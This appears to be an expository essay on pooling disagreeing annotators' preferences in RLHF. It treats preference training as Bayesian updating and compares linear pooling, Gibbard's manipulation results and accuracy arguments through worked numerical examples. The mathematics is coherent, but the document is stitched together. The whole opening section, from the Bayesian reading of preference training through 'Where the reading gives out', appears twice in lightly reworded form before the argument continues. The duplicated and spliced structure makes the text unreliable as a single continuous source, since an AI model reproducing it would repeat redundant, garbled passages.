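# Pooling many annotators' preferences when alignment is treated as Bayesian updating

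## How preference training can be read as Bayesian updating

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses and answers by sampling from it. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of writing, so it reproduces what people write, including offensive and mistaken passages. Developers therefore use preference training, in which they collect human judgements about which responses are better and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the judgements are called annotators, though a second model sometimes stands in for them. The model before preference training is called the reference model, π0.

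Preference training has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, which revises a probability distribution in light of evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to think about it. The reference model is the prior, or starting distribution. The reward, a numerical score for each response, acts as a log-likelihood, the logarithm of how well that response accounts for the evidence.

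For a single annotator, the rule then determines what the trained model should be. But training data come from many annotators who disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. One could average the distributions each annotator would arrive at, average the logarithms of their probabilities, multiply their likelihoods, or keep only their votes between pairs of responses. These methods can produce quite different models. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied a very similar choice under the name of opinion pooling, mostly for panels of experts. Much of what they proved also applies here, as long as one is careful about what exactly is being pooled.

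### From comparisons to rewards

Annotators seldom grade responses on an absolute scale. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the developer draws two responses to the same prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and many such choices make up the training data. Getting from choices to numbers takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response y has a reward r(y) and that an annotator prefers y to y' with probability

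P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the model in a larger family in which people perceive each response's reward with random noise and pick whichever looks better. Noise with a Gumbel distribution yields the logistic function.

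Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt about a disputed public question. Response A argues for one side, C argues for the other, and B sets out both. Annotator 1 leans towards A's side, and picks A over B five times in seven (odds of 5 to 2) and B over C fourteen times in fifteen (14 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so annotator 1 must pick A over C at odds of 35 to 1. Differences in reward are the logarithms of these odds, so if A's reward is set to 0, B's is −0.92 and C's is −3.56. If someone's odds do not multiply in this way, no Bradley–Terry reward matches their choices exactly, and fitting the model gives only the closest approximation.

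Setting A's reward to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change any choice probability, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model.

In practice nobody has choice frequencies for every person and every pair. Developers instead train a neural network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. The network can then score responses that no annotator saw.

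### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning calls the distribution under training a policy, π. The obvious thing to do with a reward is to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. Korbak and colleagues explain why that fails: if one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives it probability one and never produces anything else. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so better annotation would not cure it. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model:

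J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π0).

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL(π, π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under π0. β sets the weight of this penalty, so the reward counts for more when β is small. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so their large β is a small β here.) According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty also keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data.

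A few lines of algebra find the best policy. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit into a single sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to one. Let Z be its total over all responses, and divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π⋆ into the sum gives

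J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this identity and uses it to recast maximising penalised reward as matching a target distribution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gets the same π⋆ by setting derivatives to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

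For annotator 1, we assume a uniform reference model, with probability one third for each response, and β = 1. The factors exp(r) are 1, 0.4 and 1/35 for responses A, B and C. Only their ratios affect the trained model's probabilities, which are 0.70 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.02 for C. With these settings, the trained model's odds between two responses equal the odds at which the annotator picks one over the other.

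Three responses are easy to add up. For a real language model Z runs over every possible text, and nobody can compute it. Practical RLHF uses an iterative method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the model's parameters a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both Z and the reinforcement learning. They solve the formula for the reward,

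r(y) = β·log(π⋆(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z,

and notice that Z cancels as soon as one subtracts two rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. They can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The rearrangement has a use for pooling as well: once π0 and β are fixed, a reward function and a policy carry the same information, apart from the arbitrary constant. Any rule for combining annotators' rewards is also a rule for combining their policies.

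### Why the optimum counts as a posterior

Bayes' rule has a compact form in odds. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Dividing π⋆(y) by π⋆(y') gives the same pattern:

π⋆(y)/π⋆(y') = π0(y)/π0(y') × exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β).

Korbak and colleagues interpret π⋆ as the posterior that results from updating the prior π0 on evidence from the reward. In an appendix, they represent this evidence with a yes-or-no "optimality variable" O, where p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). Rewards must not exceed zero for this to be a valid probability. When β is 1, conditioning the reference model on O = 1 gives π⋆ exactly. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the trained model is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness.

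Training also has a Bayesian counterpart in variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that one cannot compute. The technique raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. At β = 1 that log-probability is log Z, and J(π) is a lower bound on it because, by the identity above, J(π) is lower than log Z by exactly KL(π, π⋆).

The Bayesian reading is most literal when the reward is pass or fail. Dymetman considers five outputs to which the base model gives probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, with only the first three valid. As β approaches zero, π⋆ approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which is the base model conditioned on validity. The probabilities of the invalid outputs fall to zero, and the valid ones keep their relative proportions. At larger values of β, the conditioning is only partial. With reward 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the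 rest, β = 1 raises the total probability of valid outputs from 50% to 73%, and β = 0.2 raises it to 99.3%.

In practice, the Bayesian view separates choosing a target from reaching it. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this separation for models that they can query but not retrain. They leave the prior unchanged and sample from an approximation to the posterior by running several attempts at a task in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and duplicating the promising ones. On three test environments, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it beat a standard reinforcement-learning method that had full access to a model's parameters. Pooling is part of choosing the target, so one can ask what target a group of annotators should define without settling on an algorithm for reaching it.

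### Where the reading gives out

The annotators' comparisons are data, but the developer uses them earlier, to fit the reward. The later "update" conditions on O = 1, the assumption that the output is good by the standard of that reward. Nobody observes O = 1, and Korbak and colleagues openly describe the evidence as coming from the assumption that the policy is optimal.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish belief posteriors from decision posteriors. A belief posterior is what someone should believe about an unknown after seeing data, given a probability model of how such data arise. A decision posterior is a rule for choosing at random among actions, picked because it scores well on some loss while staying close to a default. Both can have the exponential form of π⋆. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a loss-based update is an ordinary Bayesian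 one if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Inventing the variable O formally satisfies that condition, but it does not turn the comparisons into observations of O. I think it is safer to call π⋆ a decision posterior. Annotator 1's 0.70 for A is then a frequency with which to output A, and the derivation gives no grounds for reading it as 70% confidence that A is true or right.

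## How preference training can be read as Bayesian updating

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and a computer samples from that distribution to produce an answer. Pretraining fits the distribution to a large body of writing, so the pretrained model reproduces what people write, including offensive and mistaken passages. Developers therefore follow pretraining with preference training, in which they collect human judgements about which responses are better and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the judgements are called annotators, though a second model is sometimes used instead. The model before preference training is called the reference model, π0.

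Preference training has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, which revises a probability distribution in light of evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to think about it. The reference model is the prior, the distribution before the update. The reward, a numerical score for each response, acts as a log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the evidence is given that response.

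For a single annotator, Bayes' rule determines what the trained model should be. But training data come from many annotators who disagree, so the developer has to decide how to combine their preferences. The developer could average the distributions that each annotator would arrive at, average the logarithms of their probabilities, multiply their likelihoods, or keep only their votes between pairs of responses. These methods can produce quite different models. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied a very similar choice, called opinion pooling, mostly for panels of experts. Much of what they proved applies here, as long as one is careful about exactly what is being pooled.

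### From comparisons to rewards

Annotators seldom grade responses on an absolute scale. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the developer draws two responses to the same prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and many such choices make up the training data. Getting from choices to numbers takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response y has a reward r(y) and that an annotator prefers y to y' with probability

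P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) places this model in a larger family, in which people perceive each response's reward with random noise and pick whichever looks better. Gumbel-distributed noise yields the logistic function.

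Suppose a prompt about a disputed public question has three possible responses. Response A argues for one side, C argues for the other, and B sets out both. Annotator 1 leans towards A's side, and picks A over B five times in seven (odds of 5 to 2) and B over C fourteen times in fifteen (14 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so annotator 1 must pick A over C at odds of 35 to 1. Differences in reward are the logarithms of the odds, so if A's reward is set to 0, B's is −0.92 and C's is −3.56. If an annotator's odds do not multiply in this way, a Bradley–Terry reward can only approximate their preferences.

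Setting A's reward to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three rewards changes no choice probability, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model.

Because nobody in practice has choice frequencies for every person and every pair of responses, developers train a neural network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. The network can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

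### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning the distribution under training goes by the name of a policy, π. The obvious thing to do with a reward is to look for the policy with the highest expected reward. Korbak and colleagues explain why that fails: if one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives it probability one and never produces anything else. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so better annotation would not cure it. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model:

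J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π0).

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL(π, π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under π0. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, so the reward counts for more when β is small. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so their large β is a small β here.) According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty also serves to keep the policy near the region where the reward model had training data.

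A few lines of algebra find the best policy. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit into a single sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to one. Let Z be its total over all responses, and divide by it:

π⋆(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π⋆ into the sum gives

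J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π⋆).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π, and the remaining term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this identity and uses it to treat maximising penalised reward as the same task as matching a target distribution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gets the same π⋆ by setting derivatives to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

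For annotator 1, let the reference model be uniform and β = 1. The factors exp(r) are then 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 1/35 for C. Rescaling them to add up to one gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Because the reference model is uniform and β = 1, the trained model's odds between two responses equal the odds at which the annotator picks one over the other.

Three responses are easy to add up. For a real language model Z runs over every possible text, and nobody can compute it. Practical RLHF often uses an iterative method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the model's parameters a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both Z and the reinforcement learning. They solve the formula for the reward,

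r(y) = β·log(π⋆(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z,

and notice that Z cancels as soon as one subtracts two rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. They can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The rearrangement is useful for pooling as well. For a given π0 and β, a reward function and a policy carry the same information, apart from the arbitrary constant, so any rule for combining annotators' rewards is also a rule for combining their policies.

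### Why the optimum counts as a posterior

Bayes' rule has a compact form in odds. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Dividing π⋆(y) by π⋆(y') gives the same pattern:

π⋆(y)/π⋆(y') = π0(y)/π0(y') × exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β).

Korbak and colleagues interpret π⋆ as the posterior that results from updating the prior π0 on evidence supplied by the reward. In an appendix, they represent this evidence with a yes-or-no "optimality variable" O, where p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). Rewards must not exceed zero, so that this is a valid probability. When β = 1, conditioning the reference model π0 on O = 1 gives exactly π⋆. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive, so the trained model is the reference model conditioned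 on inoffensiveness.

Training also has a Bayesian counterpart in variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that one cannot compute. Variational inference works by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. At β = 1 that log-probability is log Z, and the identity above shows that J(π) is below it by exactly KL(π, π⋆).

The Bayesian reading is most literal when the reward is pass or fail. Dymetman considers five outputs with base-model probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are valid. As β shrinks towards zero, π⋆ approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). This limit is the base model conditioned on validity in the textbook sense, because the probability of invalid outputs falls to zero and the valid ones keep their relative proportions. At larger β, the conditioning is only partial. With reward 1 for valid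 outputs and 0 for the rest, β = 1 raises the total probability of valid outputs from 50% to 73%, and β = 0.2 raises it to 99.3%.

The Bayesian view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this separation to work with models that they can query but not retrain. They leave the prior unchanged and sample from an approximation to the posterior. To do this, they run several attempts at a task in parallel, periodically dropping unpromising ones and duplicating promising ones. In three test environments, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a reinforcement-learning method that needs full access to a model's parameters. Pooling preferences is part of choosing the target, so one can ask what distribution a group of annotators should define without settling on an algorithm.

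### Where the reading gives out

Nobody observes O = 1. The developer uses the annotators' comparisons as data earlier, when fitting the reward. The later "update" conditions on the assumption that the output is good by the standard of that reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the evidence as coming from the assumption that the policy is optimal.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish belief posteriors from decision posteriors. A belief posterior is what someone ought to believe about something unknown after seeing data, given a probability model of how such data arise. A decision posterior is a randomized rule for choosing actions that keeps some loss low while staying close to a default. Both can have the exponential form of π⋆. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a loss-based update is an ordinary Bayesian one if and only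 if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Inventing the variable O formally satisfies that condition, but it does not turn the comparisons into observations of O. It is safer to describe π⋆ as a decision posterior. Annotator 1's 0.70 for A is then a frequency with which to output A, and the derivation does not justify reading it as 70% confidence that A is true or right.

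A decision posterior is still not arbitrary. Someone who only maximises expected utility never has a reason to randomise, so their choice again collapses onto a single response. McAlinn and Takanashi show that a penalty for leaving the default, and a requirement that a problem made of independent parts have a solution made of independent parts, together restore the exponential formula. Within a broad class of penalties, only the KL divergence meets that requirement.

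The arbitrary constant in the reward is also a problem for the literal reading. With annotator 1's rewards at 0, −0.92 and −3.56, the probabilities that A, B and C are "good" are 1, 0.4 and 0.03. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these to 0.37, 0.15 and 0.01 but leaves the posterior unchanged. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds that such an update is a true conditional probability only under an extra modelling assumption, that the reference distribution, the signal and the result all belong to one joint distribution. Even then, the posterior determines only relative rewards.

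The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the data count. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability model already determines this. Halving β has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice, and for annotator 1 it changes (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) into roughly (0.86, 0.14, 0.001). Doubling it gives about (0.56, 0.35, 0.09). Nobody's opinion has changed in either case. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on such settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training without any penalty as an infinite update, one that treats the observation as absolute truth. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models does drop the penalty.

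Trained models also miss the target distribution. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that RLHF yields a conditioned version of the pretrained model. One piece of evidence against an exact match is mode collapse, in which a tuned model settles on one rewarded way of answering and neglects others that are equally good. Dymetman attributes a similar loss of variety to small values of β combined with a model family that cannot represent π⋆. A pooling rule therefore guarantees its attractive properties only for the target distribution, and the trained model has them only to the extent that training succeeds.

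### What there is to pool

Standard RLHF fits one reward to everybody's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that this presumes annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared standard. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose instead that each annotator i has their own reward function ri. Training on that person alone would aim at the policy πi, proportional to π0·exp(ri/β), which is that annotator's posterior.

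In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) define a pooling function F as a rule that takes a profile of probability distributions (P1, …, Pn), one per person, and returns a single distribution P. In their example, three climate experts put the probability of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A plain average gives 0.5, but infinitely many other rules are possible. To choose among them, Dietrich and List use the axiomatic method, which involves stating general conditions that a good rule should meet and then working out which rules meet them all. The conditions may leave one family of rules, several, or none, and if they leave none, a condition has to be dropped.

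They also insist that the right rule depends on whether the pooled opinion is meant to track the truth or to represent the members fairly, and on whether the members reasoned from shared or private information. Climate experts are all estimating the same temperature, but annotators judging A, B and C may not be estimating anything in common.

Nor is it obvious which distributions to feed into F. At least three objects are available:

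- *Policies over responses.* Each annotator contributes a posterior πi, and the pool is a distribution that the trained model can aim at directly. Combining reward functions comes to the same thing, given the conversion between rewards and policies.
- *Beliefs about the reward function.* Here the unknown is r itself. One starts from a prior over reward functions and updates on recorded comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood. The evidence is real and the result is a belief posterior, at least if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. It also registers how much someone has seen: three comparisons leave r wide open and three thousand may nearly pin it down, a difference that a single policy πi does not show.
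- *Pairwise choice probabilities.* For each pair, one records the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y'. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only this as input. It is the cheapest object to collect and it loses the most. A figure of one half for A against C fits a population of indifferent people as well as one split into two hostile camps.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat rewards and reported probabilities as separate objects to aggregate. In one of their schemes, they estimate a reward function for each annotator and aggregate the rewards. In another, they ask each annotator for a probability vector over the candidate answers and pool the vectors. They prove the two schemes equivalent for a certain family of rules, but only under the Plackett–Luce model,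 which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. Without a link of this kind between rewards and choices, an axiom about one object implies nothing about the other.

### Two annotators and three responses

Annotator 2's preferences are the reverse of annotator 1's, so annotator 2 favours C as strongly as annotator 1 favours A. The reference model is still uniform and β is still 1.

| | A | B | C |
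|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model π0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Annotator 1: reward | 0 | −0.92 | −3.56 |
| Annotator 1: posterior | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Annotator 2: reward | −3.56 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Annotator 2: posterior | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

Annotator 1 prefers A to B with probability 5/7, B to C with probability 14/15, and A to C with probability 35/36. For annotator 2, these probabilities are 1/15, 2/7 and 1/36.

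Response B is the compromise. Neither annotator likes it best, but each greatly prefers it to the other's favourite. If the two annotators count equally, then by symmetry the group must give A and C the same probability, so only the probability of B remains to be chosen. Each annotator puts it at 0.28. Should the group do the same, because the two already agree on B, or should it go higher, because B is the only response that both find tolerable?

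## Linear pooling: averaging the annotators' distributions

Linear pooling leaves B at 0.28. It sets the group's probability for each response to a weighted average of the annotators' probabilities:

π(y) = w1·π1(y) + … + wn·πn(y).

The weights are fixed, nonnegative and sum to one. With equal weights for annotators 1 and 2, the pool is (0.36, 0.28, 0.36). The response that both annotators can accept is now the least probable of the three, and the model gives a one-sided response 72% of the time.

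One can sample from this distribution by picking an annotator at random, with probability equal to their weight, and generating the whole response from the model trained on that annotator alone. Averaging the models' predictions at every token (a word or part of a word) with the same weights produces a different distribution. Suppose a response begins with a phrase that annotator 1's model uses often and annotator 2's rarely. The random choice then probably fell on annotator 1, so annotator 1's model should count for more in the rest of the response.

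### The axioms and the theorem

An event, in this setting, is any set of responses. "The response takes a side" is the event that contains A and C. Two axioms about events pick out linear pooling:

- *Eventwise independence:* the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event.
- *Unanimity preservation:* if all the distributions are identical, the pool equals them.

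Dietrich and List trace eventwise independence to the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should come from its members' opinions on that issue. Together with unanimity preservation, it requires the pool to give B a probability of 0.28, as both annotators do. Under eventwise independence, the pooled probability of B depends only on the probabilities the annotators give B, so it must be the same as if they also agreed about A and C. In that case, unanimity preservation requires 0.28.

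Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two possible responses, linear pooling functions are the only ones that satisfy both axioms for every combination of individual distributions.

The proof must first show that one formula covers all events, since eventwise independence seems to allow a separate formula for each. The following argument is a simplified version of one in Dietrich and List (2017), *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. If every annotator gives C probability zero, the pool must too, by the reasoning just applied to B. The event "A or C" is then as probable as A for each annotator and for the pool, so the formulas for A and "A or C" turn the same inputs into the same output. With the roles of A and C reversed, the formula for C also matches the formula for "A or C", so A and C share one formula, G.

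Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give the rest of the proof. Let annotator i assign probability ai to A and bi to C, so that "A or C" has probability ai + bi. The pooled probabilities must add up in the same way:

G(a1 + b1, …, an + bn) = G(a1, …, an) + G(b1, …, bn).

This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation. Because G is never negative, it must be a weighted sum, G(x1, …, xn) = w1x1 + … + wnxn. If every annotator is certain of an event, the pool must be certain too, so the weights add up to one.

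The argument fails with only two responses, because every annotator is then certain of "A or C", which no longer links A to C. Other rules become possible, such as taking the median of three annotators' probabilities. With three responses, the median fails because the results may not add up to 1. For example, if we add a third annotator whose posterior is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), the medians are 0.10, 0.28 and 0.10, which add up to only 0.48.

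The theorem also rules out weights that vary by event, even though an annotator can know a lot about one kind of response and little about another. Suppose annotator 1 gets a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The pooled probabilities are then 0.564, 0.28 and 0.36, which add up to 1.204. Rescaling them to add up to one would make A's pooled probability depend on the probabilities the annotators give B and C, which violates eventwise independence. A developer can still vary the weights from prompt to prompt, because each prompt has its own distribution. For example, doctors could get more weight on medical questions, as long as their weight is the same for every possible answer to a given question.

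Dietrich and List (2017) apply the same approach to pairwise choice probabilities, where each person assigns probabilities to statements of the form "x ranks above y". With more than two options, eventwise independence and a stronger unanimity condition again allow only weighted averages. In Arrow's voting theorem, similar axioms for plain rankings allow only dictatorship. Dictatorship is a weighted average that gives one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and it is the only kind available when every input and output must be 0 or 1.

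### What eventwise independence protects and what it ignores

A practical argument for eventwise independence is that nobody can manipulate the result by changing the list of events. In Dietrich and List's example, adding "hail" to a weather panel's agenda cannot change the panel's probability of snow. McConway proved that this stability is equivalent to eventwise independence. For a language model, it means that splitting B into versions with and without statistics does not by itself change the pooled probability of A. Adding a new candidate response can still change that probability, because it changes the annotators' own posteriors before pooling.

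Eventwise independence is less attractive for composite events. Dietrich and List see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and about wind separately. "The response takes a side" is also a composite event. Annotators 1 and 2 each give it 0.72, for opposite reasons. Two annotators indifferent between A and C, each with the posterior (0.36, 0.28, 0.36), would also give it 0.72. Linear pooling produces the same model from both pairs, even though only the first pair has a conflict for B to resolve.

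### Choosing an annotator at random

Random selection gives each group of annotators a share of the responses proportional to its size. Suppose 90% of annotators have annotator 1's preferences and 10% have annotator 2's. The pool gives C a probability of 0.088, more than four times the 0.02 it would get from the majority alone. The majority cannot lower this probability below 0.07, however strongly it dislikes C.

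Proportional representation has long been studied in elections. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes one standard, justified representation, which requires proportional representation for every group of voters who approve the same candidates. Such standards usually assume several winners or complete rankings from every voter, but a language model usually gives a user one response at a time. If a tenth of annotators hold a minority view, that view therefore gets its proportional share only across many responses, and a user who asks the same question twice may get arguments for opposite sides.

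Linear pooling preserves harmful responses in the same way that it preserves minority preferences. The pooled probability of a response y is at least wi·πi(y) for every annotator i. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted annotators has a posterior that assigns a probability of one half to usable instructions in response to a question about poisons. The pooled model then gives such instructions at least once in every 200 responses to that question on average, whatever the other 99 annotators want. Geometric averages have the opposite weakness, since a single probability of zero makes the average zero.

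A defender of linear pooling can reply that deciding whose distributions to pool is a separate task. The developer could give that annotator a weight of zero, or remove forbidden responses from every posterior before averaging. Either remedy works, but both require a judgement about harm that does not follow from the two axioms.

Another argument for random selection is that it gives people no reason to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules that turn ranked ballots into probabilities. One such rule draws a ballot from a hat and adopts its top option. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then its author wants their true favourite at the top, so nobody gains by lying. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options and no ties on the ballots, the only rules that prevent gains from lying and also give probability zero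 to any option that everyone ranks below some other option are lotteries over dictators, like the draw from the hat. He regarded all the manipulation-proof rules in his theorem as "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide.

His guarantee does not apply to averages of annotators' posteriors. The hat rule uses only the top choice on each ballot, so in the running example it would produce A half the time, C half the time and B never. Linear pooling uses all of πi, which depends on how strong annotator i's preferences appear, so annotators have a reason to exaggerate. If annotator 1 always picks A over the alternatives, π1 approaches (1, 0, 0) and the pool approaches (0.51, 0.14, 0.35). Annotator 1's expected reward, by their true preferences, rises from −1.54 to −1.37. Annotator 1 still benefits from exaggerating if they also care about the penalty for moving away from the reference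 model. If annotator 2 exaggerates in the same way, the pool's probability of B approaches 0.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a lottery that does keep the guarantee. The lottery selects one person at random and deploys the impact that person considers ideal. A single model can meet the average of these ideals, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. But the lottery ignores how much people care. When a majority has a weak preference and a minority has a strong one, it still mostly follows the majority, which harms the minority disproportionately. On the paper's four datasets, the welfare loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average.

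Gibbard also proved that the only honest rules that never produce a lottery everyone would exchange for another are dictatorships. In the running example, both annotators would exchange the linear pool for (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), which gives B more probability. Each annotator's expected reward rises from −1.54 to −1.35, or from −1.54 to −1.41 after deducting the penalty for leaving the reference model. Both annotators are therefore better off without linear pooling by the objective the developer would use to train a model for either one alone. I think this is the most serious objection to linear pooling as a way of combining preferences.

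### The argument from accuracy

The comparison between these two distributions comes out the other way if the annotators' probabilities are beliefs. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, argues that a group's probabilities should always be a weighted average of its members'. His argument has two premises:

- The value of a group's probabilities lies in their accuracy, and the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper. "Strictly proper" means that anyone who holds a probability expects it to score better than any other. One such measure is the squared difference between the probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0.
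- If every member expects one set of probabilities to be more accurate than another, the less accurate set cannot be the group's.

A theorem connects these premises to linear pooling. If a set of probabilities is not a weighted average of the members' own, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. The members never all expect the same alternative to be more accurate than a weighted average they already have.

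Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is correct, and that each annotator's posterior gives their beliefs about which one. Under the squared measure, an annotator expects a distribution to be more accurate the smaller the sum of its squared differences from their own. For both annotators, that sum is 0.231 for the linear pool and 0.304 for (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), so both expect the linear pool to be more accurate.

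Both annotators expect the alternative to be less accurate than the linear pool but still prefer it, because accuracy and the training objective measure distance in opposite directions. With a logarithmic score, annotator i's expected loss of accuracy from adopting the pool is KL(πi, π), which is 0.41 for the linear pool and 0.51 for the alternative. The training objective from the previous section falls short of its maximum by β·KL(π, πi), which is 0.80 for the linear pool and 0.66 for the alternative. This shortfall is large when a pool often produces responses that the annotator would almost never choose, and the linear pool produces each annotator's least favourite response 36% of the time. The training objective seems the more relevant standard because annotators' posteriors are frequencies for producing responses.

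Accuracy is a good argument for linear pooling when there is a true answer. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three people guess the weight of a prize marrow as 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and the true weight is 91. The average guess has a squared error of about 22, while a guess picked at random from the three has an expected squared error of about 31. Averaging beats random selection whenever the guesses differ. A language model that samples its responses doesn't get this benefit, because sampling from the linear pool is the same as selecting an annotator at random.

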